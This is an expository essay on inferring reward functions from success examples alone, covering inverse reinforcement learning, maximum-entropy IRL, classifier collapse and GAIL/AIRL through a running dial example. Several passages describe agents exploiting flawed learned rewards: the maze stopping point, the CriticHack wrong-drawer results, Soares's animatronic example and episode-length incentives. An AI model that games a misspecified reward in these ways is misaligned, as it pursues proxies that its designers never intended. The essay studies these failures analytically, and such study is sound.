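# Learning Reward Functions from Positive Examples Only, and the Role of Local Optima

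## What a reward function is and why good examples alone do not fix one

A reward function assigns each state of the world, or each state and action together, a number for how desirable it is. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. Engineers often write the reward function by hand, but they can also infer it from data. In many applications, the data contain only examples of success, such as recordings of an expert at work or photographs of the finished job. These examples show where the reward should be high but not where it should be low. A function that gives the same high reward everywhere would therefore fit them, but it couldn't be used to train an agent because it wouldn't favour any behaviour over another.

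### States, policies, reward and value

For a robot that puts plates on a shelf, the state at a given moment includes the positions of its arm and the plates. The robot's actions are motor commands, and its policy is the rule for picking an action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the robot collects more reward.

Reward differs from value, which is the total future reward expected from a state. For a robot that starts in state s and follows its policy from there,

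V(s) = E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

where E averages over everything that might happen and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A plate held just above the shelf may earn no reward at all and still have a high value, because the rewarded state is one movement away.

An observer can easily mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may much prefer ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that had learned to value vegetables in themselves would not.

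Their formal model shows how much damage the mix-up can do. An agent waits in a common state, gets a reward of −1 for passing through an intermediate state, collects a large reward, and goes back to waiting. Say the large reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, so the loop earns a little under 1 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 because good things follow it. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 5 per step and the loop earns about 1, so the agent stays. The true reward there is −1 per step, and no policy in this model does worse. The result depends on the agent being able to stay in the intermediate state and needing a long time to reach the large reward again, which is true of only some tasks.

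Robotics researchers use the word "reward" even more loosely. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found the word used for success probabilities, completion percentages, preference scores and expected future returns.

### Data in which nothing is bad

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, usually with actions, in which someone does the task well. A success example is a single state in which the task is already done, with no record of how it was reached. Success examples are much easier to provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that a few pictures of the finished scene may be enough to start from, though its method also had the user label about 50 of the robot's own outcomes, so it did not learn from good examples alone. Unlabelled data are states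 or recordings that nobody has judged. Some may be good and some bad, and an agent produces many of them just by acting.

Robot datasets tend to contain only successful examples because most are built to train policies by imitation, and robots should not imitate failures. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds that collecting failures takes time and endangers hardware, and that dataset builders often filter out the failures that do occur. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) also reports that failed and near-failed runs are discarded or labelled only coarsely. *RoboReward* (2026), a project to train general reward models for robots, created failure examples from successful recordings to correct this imbalance.

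Sometimes the filtering happens before anyone collects data. Wolf, Benaim and Galanti (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of the Set of Local Maxima*, give the example of genes. Biologists mostly observe variants that are viable and require few of the cell's resources to express, because selection has removed the others. Similarly, architects discard worse plans and illegal ones, so we see only houses built from the plans that remain.

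Tian, Wu and Bajcsy compared three robot reward models with human judges on pairs of real robot runs. The models ranked the two runs as the humans did 72 to 77 per cent of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50. In one of the researchers' own recordings, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the instruction had told it to avoid, and all three models gave it high rewards. The lower agreement on harder tasks does not by itself show that the training data is at fault, since those tasks are also harder to judge. One of the models agreed better with the human judges once Tian and colleagues included videos of real failures in its prompt, which is more direct evidence that the lack of bad examples matters.

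### A dial with three good settings

For example, suppose a dial has whole-number settings from 0 to 10. Its owner has left it at 2, 3 and 7, and we have no record of the owner rejecting any setting. We want to infer a reward for each of the eleven settings. Here are three candidates.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
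| Spikes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad hump | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards give the top score to 2, 3 and 7, so all are consistent with what the owner did, but they would train very different agents. With the constant reward, an agent that finds the dial at 10 has no reason to turn it. With the spikes, the agent does well once it lands on one of the three settings, but at 10 the reward doesn't indicate which way to turn, and the agent will avoid 4 even if the owner would have been happy there. With the hump, the agent may settle on 5, which is fine if the owner likes middling settings but useless if 2 and 3 suit one purpose and 7 suits another.

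More observations of good settings help less than one might hope. If the owner is next seen at 5, the spiked reward is wrong, and the obvious repair is to add a fourth spike. The constant reward is consistent with any good setting we observe. If all eleven settings were equally good, a hundred visits confined to three of them would be a strange coincidence. But using that as evidence against the constant reward requires an assumption about how the owner chooses, and hence about the settings the owner passed over.

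Gold proved a general version of this asymmetry for language learning, where a language is a set of permitted strings. As *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) recounts, Gold showed that for most classes of languages, no learner can identify a language from positive examples alone, because the examples cannot distinguish it from a larger language that contains it. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the result to detecting false output from a language model. The task is as hard as Gold's when the detector learns only from correct examples, but it is always possible in the limit when the detector also has labelled errors. These are worst-case theorems about unlimited streams of examples, and they do not rule out success on a particular robot task with sensible assumptions, but they do suggest that adding many more successes is a poor substitute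 for including a few failures.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, has faced this problem from the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. For any policy, this set includes the constant reward, which Martin's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes to having only positive examples. The set also includes every positive multiple of any reward that fits. These multiples are harmless because an agent behaves the same way whether the prize is 1 or 5.

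### How a classifier collapses

Training a classifier to recognise good settings and using its output as the reward does not solve this problem. Let c(s) be the probability the classifier gives to "good" at setting s. With only positive examples, the usual training loss is the average of −ln c(s) over those examples. A classifier with c = 0.9 at the examples 2, 3 and 7 and c = 0.1 everywhere else looks sensible, and its loss is about 0.105. But a classifier with c = 1 at every setting has a loss of 0, the minimum possible, so training favours this constant reward over the better candidate.

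One-class classification, which tries to draw a boundary around a single class of data, has dealt with this problem for years, mostly to detect anomalies. A well-known method, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map normal data to points close to a fixed centre. Anomalies should then be mapped further away. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes how this can fail. If every weight in the network is zero, every input is mapped to the same point, and if that point is the centre, the loss is as low as it can be.

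There are workarounds. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), the inventors of Deep SVDD found that a learnable centre and bias terms in the network each lead to collapse, and that bounded activation functions are best avoided. *Why do Angular Margin Losses work well for Semi-Supervised Anomalous Sound Detection?* (2023) describes giving the network a second task that a constant output cannot perform, such as reconstructing its input or sorting data into several classes. These measures block the exact collapse, but they give the network no information about which inputs are bad. A detector that works perfectly still measures how unfamiliar an input is, so it would mark setting 4 on the dial as unfamiliar even though the owner might like it very much.

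### Where the contrast can come from

Something has to push the score down where there are no examples. A line of probability shows what is missing. *MURAL* (2021), a method for learning from success examples, treats them as samples from p(s | e = 1), the distribution of states given that the task has succeeded, and seeks p(e = 1 | s), the chance of success given the state. By Bayes' rule,

p(e = 1 | s) = p(s | e = 1) · p(e = 1) / p(s).

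The examples inform only the first factor on the right. The denominator, which is how common the state is in general, has to come from somewhere else, and so does the overall rate of success. Methods for learning a reward from good data differ a great deal in what they put in that place:

- IRL, including its maximum-entropy form, lowers the reward of behaviour that was open to the demonstrator and that the demonstrator did not choose, such as turning the dial to 9.
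- A classifier can take the states that the agent itself reaches during training as its negatives.
- Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning uses unjudged data and allows for the good examples hidden among them.
- A method can assume that points close to an example are worse than the example, so that 6 and 8 score below 7.
- A method can spoil good data on purpose, for instance by shuffling the frames of a successful recording, and score the result low.
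- A probability density must add up to 1 over all states, so raising it at 7 takes something away elsewhere.

Each of these is a guess about where the bad states are, and most of them can fail even on the dial. The owner may never have tried 9. The agent may reach 3 and have it marked as a failure. Settings 2 and 3 are adjacent, so they cannot both score higher than their neighbours.

### Three roles for local optima

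A local maximum is a point that scores higher than every sufficiently close point, though perhaps lower than distant ones. The term has three different roles in this literature, and a claim about one often has no bearing on the others.

Sometimes the learner is supposed to produce a local maximum. Wolf, Benaim and Galanti assume that every training sample is a local maximum of an unknown score among the points that satisfy unknown constraints, and they train a network to predict which of two nearby points scores higher. They call the score a "value function", but they say explicitly that they do not mean the term from reinforcement learning, and their setting has no actions or future rewards.

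A person's demonstration can also be only locally optimal. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) describes a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Any small change to the driving would make it worse, but a different route would have been better. An algorithm that assumes the driver chose the best possible route will wrongly assign the better route a lower reward.

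A learned reward function can also have peaks that nobody intended. A post that Robohub republished as *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) gives the example of a maze in which the goal lies just behind a wall. A smoothed success classifier gives high rewards to the near side of the wall, since it is close to the goal in a straight line, so the agent stops there and never reaches the goal, even though the goal scores highest. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model called Robometer. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within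 the margin of error. Robometer's rewards barely distinguished opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one, so, unlike in the maze, a more thorough search would not have fixed this.

The same thing could happen, with higher stakes, to an AI system that learns what people want from examples. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) calls this the problem of unforeseen maximums, where the highest-scoring outcome may be one that no human had thought of. In Soares's example, the training set contains happy people, rated high, and suffering people, rated low. A system might infer that human-shaped things professing happiness are what matters, and build animatronic ones, because nobody thought to include a happy-looking machine with a low rating. The system could make this mistake even though its training set includes some bad examples.

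## Inverse reinforcement learning and the alternatives a demonstrator passed over

Someone who turns a dial down from 8 to 7 could have left it at 8 or turned it up to 9. Inverse reinforcement learning uses rejected options like these in place of the missing bad examples. Nobody has labelled them bad, but if the person was pursuing some reward and knew where each option led, the rejected options can't have been better than the chosen one. How much we learn from this depends on which options we think the person had and how well we think the person chooses.

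### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose the dial moves one click at a time, so that at each setting its owner can turn it down, leave it or turn it up. (At 0 and 10, turning it further does nothing.) This owner always turns it towards 7 and then leaves it there. With finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell's test in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for whether a reward makes such a policy optimal is a list of linear inequalities, one for every state i and every action a that the policy does not take there:

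(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

In the formula, R lists the rewards of all the states. P₁(i) lists the probability of reaching each state from state i under the policy's action, and Pₐ(i) does the same for the alternative. The matrix P₁ stacks the policy's lists, and I is the identity matrix. Since (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value V of every state under the policy, the policy's action must lead, on average, to a state at least as valuable as the one the alternative would lead to.

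If the reward is 1 at setting 7 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, then V(7) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, V(8) = 9 and V(9) = 8.1. At 8, turning down, as the owner does, leads to a value of 10, staying put to 9 and turning up to 8.1, so both inequalities hold. If the reward were at 9 instead, turning up from 8 would be better than turning down, so the inequalities would exclude that reward. But if the reward is 0 everywhere, all the values are 0 and every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so comparing the owner's actions with the alternatives excludes many wrong rewards but not this useless one.

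Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric picture of this. Each inequality multiplies R by a vector, which we can plot as a point, and a reward fits if all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin. When the origin is outside the cloud of points, infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly better than its alternatives. When it is on the edge, rewards exist that make the policy optimal, but only in a tie. When the points surround the origin, nothing useful fits. Someone who flips a light switch at every step, though they could leave it alone, is a case of this: off must be at least as valuable as on, and on at least as valuable as off, so the two states must have the same reward. (Komanduru and Honorio write that no nonzero reward fits in such cases, which overlooks the constant ones.)

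They also point out that, when a strict solution exists, IRL is a one-class classification problem, or a two-class problem in which the origin is the only negative example. Unlike the data points for the classifiers in the previous section, each point here already compares an action the demonstrator took with one they didn't.

### Margins and sparsity

To get rid of the all-zero reward, Ng and Russell added two preferences. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, their linear program maximises

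Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R] − λ Σᵢ |R(i)|, with every |R(i)| ≤ R_max.

The first sum is the margin by which the policy's action beats the next best one, added up over states. The second is a penalty that favours rewards with few nonzero entries. R_max caps the reward because doubling the reward doubles the margin.

If the dial has a reward of c at setting 7 and zero elsewhere, the margin is c at settings 6, 7 and 8, 0.9c at 5 and 9, and so on down to about 0.53c at 0, for a total of 8.93c. The objective is therefore c(8.93 − λ). With λ below 8.93, c goes up to the cap. With λ above 8.93, the best c is 0, which gives the useless all-zero reward again. The owner's behaviour does not determine the size of c in either case. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the same tendency in Ng and Russell's examples, where a larger λ gave a simpler reward. Choosing a sparse reward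 may well be sensible, but the choice relies on an assumption about rewards in general.

The margin has a further problem if the owner likes 2, 3 and 7 equally, because staying at 2 then cannot be clearly better than moving to 3. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, sums up the criticism that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount. A person who sometimes makes mistakes will not provide such a demonstration.

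In practice, we usually have a few recordings of the demonstrator, not the whole policy, so Ng and Russell's third algorithm generates the alternatives itself. According to The Gradient, it starts with a random policy and picks a reward under which the demonstrator outscores that policy. It then trains a new policy on that reward, adds it to the set of alternatives, and picks a reward again. The alternatives improve as these steps repeat, so the demonstrator has to outscore increasingly plausible behaviour.

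### From a winner to a probability

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the demonstrator's path have the highest reward. They describe each path ζ a person might take by its features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum, θ·f(ζ). They look for a probability distribution over paths whose average features equal f̃, the average over the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which is as close to uniform as the condition allows. Any other would favour some paths for no reason found in the features.

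To derive it, maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Give the first constraint the multipliers θ and the second the multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)) over every possible path ζ′.

The multipliers are the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

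Fitting θ means maximising the average log probability of the demonstrations, θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ). The gradient of ln Z is the average of f(ζ) under the model, so the gradient of the whole expression is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. If they make fewer left turns than it predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. All the contrast comes from Z, the normaliser, because it includes every path the demonstrator could have taken. Adding the same amount to the reward of every path multiplies Z and the numerator equally and gains nothing. The all-zero reward now makes a definite prediction, that people choose among paths at random, and demonstrations can count against it.

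### The dial, with and without structure

The owner who left the dial at 2, 3 and 7 could have chosen any of the eleven settings directly, so each path is a single choice. If those three settings have reward w and the other eight have reward 0, each sample has probability e^w/(3e^w + 8).

| w | Probability of each of 2, 3 and 7 | Probability of each other setting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.727 |
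| 2 | 0.245 | 0.033 | 0.265 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.006 | 0.047 |
| w → ∞ | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

At w = 0, the model gives the three favoured settings a total probability of 3/11, but the owner chose one of them every time, so the gradient is 1 − 3/11 = 0.727. The gradient shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero, so w increases without limit and the model's probability for every other setting falls towards zero. Compared with the constant reward, this family can make the three samples at most (11/3)³, or about 49, times as likely.

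A penalty on w stops its growth. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit, w settles where the gradient is also 0.1, at ln 24, or about 3.18. The model then gives the favoured settings a total probability of 90 per cent rather than 100. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that such a penalty corresponds to allowing for some error in the measured average features. With only three observations, we should allow for quite a lot. A penalty of 8/11 or more returns w to 0.

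The tidy result in this example depends on our choosing in advance to put the same reward on exactly the observed settings. If every setting has its own weight, the fit produces the spikes from the previous section, and 4 scores as badly as 10. If the features are the setting x and its square x², the fitted reward is a parabola. Matching the samples' average of 4 and their average square of 20.7 puts the peak at about 3.8. The best whole-number setting is therefore 4, where the owner never left the dial, and setting 1 scores higher than setting 7. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrations' average features, but it does not require any individual demonstration to be even a local maximum of the reward.

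Cognitive psychologists call a simpler version of this idea the size principle. Suppose the owner is happy with some unbroken range of settings and picks at random within it. The range 2 to 7 contains six settings, so each sample has probability 1/6. The range 0 to 10 contains eleven, so each has probability 1/11. Three samples that fall within both ranges therefore favour the narrower one by a factor of (11/6)³, or about 6.2. Five more samples between 2 and 7 would raise the ratio to about 128. This ratio measures the "strange coincidence" described in the previous section. Maximum-entropy IRL gives the same result when the reward is very large and equal across a range.

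The principle depends on how the examples were chosen. If somebody picked three settings for unrelated reasons and then found that the owner liked them all, that result is equally likely under both ranges, and the ratio is 1. The principle also depends on which sets we consider. Settings 4, 5 and 6 are included only because we require unbroken ranges. If we allowed any set of settings, the examples would be 2³, or 8, times as likely under {2, 3, 7} as under the range 2 to 7.

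### Which alternatives go into the normaliser

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and used a map with more than 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

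On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3 per cent for a maximum-margin method and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The prediction matched at least nine tenths of the distance on 53.0 per cent of trips, compared with 46.6 and 43.1 per cent for the other two methods. These are improvements in predicting experienced drivers, but they don't show what would happen if an agent searched hard for the route with the highest learned reward, including routes no taxi driver would consider.

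To save time, Ziebart and colleagues built the normaliser from a smaller class of reasonably good paths, so the fitted weights reflect no direct comparison with absurd routes. That seems a sound choice for predicting taxi routes, since it focuses the comparison on differences drivers care about. Other methods narrow the set of alternatives differently. Levine and Koltun's method approximates the normaliser close to each demonstration, and adversarial imitation draws the alternatives from the agent's own attempts.

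It also matters whether the alternatives are whole routes or single turns. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that evaluates each option at a junction by the best route available from there splits the traffic evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets a half and the others a quarter each. If taxis used the three routes equally, the junction model could fit their behaviour only by assigning different rewards to equally good routes. On the Pittsburgh data, however, the two approaches performed similarly, and routes based on the junction model's learned costs matched 77.7 per cent of the distance.

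Ziebart and colleagues' formula is exact when each action has only one possible result, but when results are random they needed an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The later maximum causal entropy version avoids this approximation by adding an entropy bonus to each decision. The probability of action a in state s becomes exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over all actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular form of IRL at the time. Economists had already been using the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026) proves the equivalence in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. In the economists' version, people always take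 the best option, but random shifts in taste that the observer can't see change which option is best.

### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

Even if we watched the demonstrator forever and knew exactly how often they take each action in each state, several quite different rewards could still be right.

Constants in the reward remain undetermined, as before, and so does its scale if the demonstrator always takes the best action. Maximum-entropy IRL appears to fix the scale, since w = 2 and w = 4 predict different frequencies on the dial, but it does so by assuming how reliably people pick the better option. If the probability of a setting is proportional to exp(βr), where β measures that reliability, the data determine only the product βr. An owner with strong preferences who chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Even r = −2 with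 β = −1, which describes an owner who seeks out what they dislike, fits as well as r = 2 with β = 1.

Potential-based shaping is a larger ambiguity. Take any function Φ of the state and replace the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a long run, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no choice of actions can change that. In the soft model, Q(s, a) drops by Φ(s) for every action in state s, V(s) drops by the same amount, and the probabilities stay as they were.

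This can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Take the click-by-click dial, with a reward of 1 at 7, and let Φ be the value function. At setting 8, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for turning down, −0.9 for leaving the dial alone and −1.71 for turning up. At 7, the shaped reward for leaving it alone is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The shaped reward is never above 0, yet it leads to the same behaviour as the original. Suppose someone then rewires the dial so that "down" raises the setting. An agent with the original reward would learn the new controls and return to 7. An agent with the shaped reward would keep choosing "down" from 8 and end up at 10, still receiving the maximum reward of 0 at every step.

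In the soft model with known dynamics, discount and reliability, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang gives this theorem, which goes back to work by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) states the theorem in another form. For any value function, exactly one reward produces both the observed policy and that value function, so there are as many candidate rewards as value functions. The paper then chooses among them by preferring sparse or low-rank rewards, which is similar to Ng and Russell's penalty.

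Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can greatly narrow the possible rewards. On the clickable dial, a shaping term is independent of the action only if Φ is the same at neighbouring settings, and hence everywhere. If the owner is soft-optimal with known reliability, the reward is therefore determined up to a constant. Econometricians more often fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction because it rules out no pattern of behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one of the equivalent rewards. But the selected reward may not be the true one, which can matter, as in the example of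 the rewired knob.

Two results make the picture somewhat worse. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to general states and actions, including continuous ones, and the reward can also take any value wherever the demonstrator has no chance of going. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which a follower responds to another player, with the easier goal of finding a reward that reproduces the follower's best responses. Even this can be impossible when all the data come from one fixed pair of policies. The paper's error bound for recovering the exact reward depends on one over the probability of the rarest action, a quantity that can be exponentially large. In the dial example, the owner picks setting 9 about once in 170 visits at w = 4 and about once in 66,000 at w = 10, so it takes longer to learn how bad people think something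 is when they are better at avoiding it.

All of this assumes that we have the right model of how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined what happens when we don't. The model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator was not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, was robust to many kinds, in that the learned reward still led to the right optimal policies. The maximum causal entropy model fell between the two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the ambiguity of the reward under the same three models. I don't think these results justify trusting the Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy models with people who have systematic biases, because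 those biases may be among the errors the models are not robust to.

### Watching the same person in several tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the ambiguity by varying the task. A person has the same hidden reward θ in every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers, and each task adds a known reward R, such as a prize for parking. The person acts optimally for θ + R. Two candidates for θ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. We can separate any other pair, θ and θ′, by setting R = −θ′. The total reward is then zero under θ′, so every policy is optimal. Under θ, some states are better than others, and we can build a task in which the person's behaviour shows this.

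A learner that can choose the tasks needs very few of them to determine the rewards. Suppose the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the reward at setting 0 is fixed at 0. From each other setting, the owner can either stay there for good or move to 0 for good. If the owner stays at 7, then θ(7) is at least 0. The learner next adds a known penalty of 0.5 at 7. If the owner now leaves, θ(7) is at most 0.5, so the learner tries a penalty of 0.25. Each task halves the uncertainty at all ten settings at once, so seven tasks determine every reward to within 0.01. The known rewards also fix the scale, because the hidden rewards are measured against them.

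Real tasks can arrive in any order. For that case, Amin and colleagues have the agent propose a policy in each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps a region of rewards that remain possible, acts on the reward at its centre, and cuts the region through the middle after each mistake. With d unknown rewards, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. In the dial example, with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. This bound holds for any sequence of tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any method must make a number of mistakes proportional to d ln(1/ε).

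The person in this second arrangement has to recognise when the agent's policy is bad, so the agent no longer learns from good examples alone. The bound limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find θ. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration without ever learning why it was good.

That may be enough for many purposes, since we want a reward that works in new environments more than we want the exact one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments can guarantee transfer without fully identifying the reward, if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent. This means the environments have to differ in what actions do. Amin and colleagues show that changing only the known reward can fail. In their example, the person can't control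 the environment, so changing the reward doesn't affect what happens.

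## Classifiers that separate success examples from the agent's own states

The normaliser in maximum-entropy IRL is easy to compute for a dial with eleven settings, but a robot that sees through a camera has far too many alternatives to list. It is easier to compare the good examples with the agent's own states, because the agent constantly produces new ones during training and most are bad at first. A classifier called a discriminator can learn to tell the two apart, and its output can then serve as the reward.

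### How the loop works

The agent first acts for a while, perhaps at random. The discriminator trains on the success examples, labeled 1, and the agent's recent states, labeled 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that the agent reaches states with higher scores. The agent's states now look more like the examples, so the discriminator is out of date and trains again with the agent's new states.

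The best-known version is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real photographs. GAIL works from demonstrations that include actions, and it looks for a policy π and a discriminator D that solve

min over π, max over D: E_expert[ln D(s, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

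The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over the agent's own behaviour. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and λ sets how much randomness counts in its favour. (Ho and Ermon give the agent's data the label 1, so their D is one minus this one.)

Let p(s) be the share of the examples at state s and q(s) the share of the agent's data there. The discriminator's score at s affects the objective only through p ln D + q ln(1 − D). Setting the derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

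D*(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)).

On the dial, 2, 3 and 7 each make up a third of the examples. If the agent picks settings uniformly at random, q is 1/11 everywhere, and setting 3 scores 0.333/(0.333 + 0.091), or about 0.79. The scores then change with the agent's behaviour:

| What the agent does | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 7 | Score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any setting at random | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
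| Always picks 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | undetermined |
| Picks 2, 3 and 7 equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undetermined |

An agent that always picks 3 lowers the score of 3, so it can then score better by also trying 2 and 7. Once it picks the three settings as often as they occur in the examples, it gains nothing by changing. If we ignore the entropy term, substituting D* into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between p and q) minus ln 4. In Ho and Ermon's units, this distance is 0.73 for the random agent and 0 for the one that matches the examples.

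Ho and Ermon also proved that this is closely related to the previous section's method. If we run maximum causal entropy IRL and then train an agent on the learned reward, the agent's states and actions are distributed like the expert's, and the penalty on the reward function determines how we measure any mismatch. With no penalty, the match has to be exact, so an agent with only a few recordings would have to avoid any state or action not in them, as with the spiked reward on the dial. GAIL uses a penalty that produces the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its discriminator is a neural network, which tends to give similar scores to similar states, so in practice the agent can get some reward for coming close to the expert's states.

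The policy in this objective receives the reward −ln(1 − D) at each step, while other versions of the method use ln D or ln D − ln(1 − D). All three increase with D, but the choice can matter when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. Since −ln(1 − D) is never negative, an agent may gain by prolonging the episode, whereas with ln D, which is never positive, it may gain by ending the episode early.

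Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from agents they had trained on the true reward. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every amount of data tested, whereas behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, never exceeded 60 per cent. Cloning needed less data on one task, Reacher. Although GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, it took about as much practice in the environment as training the experts on the true reward.

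### A reward for one agent

In the last row of the table, every setting the agent still visits scores 0.5. The formula gives 0/0 for the others, so training doesn't determine their scores. A new agent trained on this reward and starting at 10 would have no reliable reason to turn the dial. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise reports that a converged discriminator cannot train a policy from scratch.

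Real training usually stops before the scores are completely flat. But by then the discriminator has mostly learned how this agent still differs from the expert, and another agent may differ in other ways. Keeping the first discriminator would work on the dial, because the random agent has tried all eleven settings. In a large environment, a random agent sees only a small part of what a trained one can reach, so the early discriminator's scores for the rest are guesses.

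Fu and colleagues' own method, AIRL, gets a lasting reward out of the loop by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

The agent's probability of taking the action, π(a|s), is known, so only f has to be learned. When the agent matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but exp f now equals the expert's action probability, so f can still vary. If the action is choosing a setting, f(3) is ln(1/3), or about −1.1, and f is much lower at settings the owner rarely chooses.

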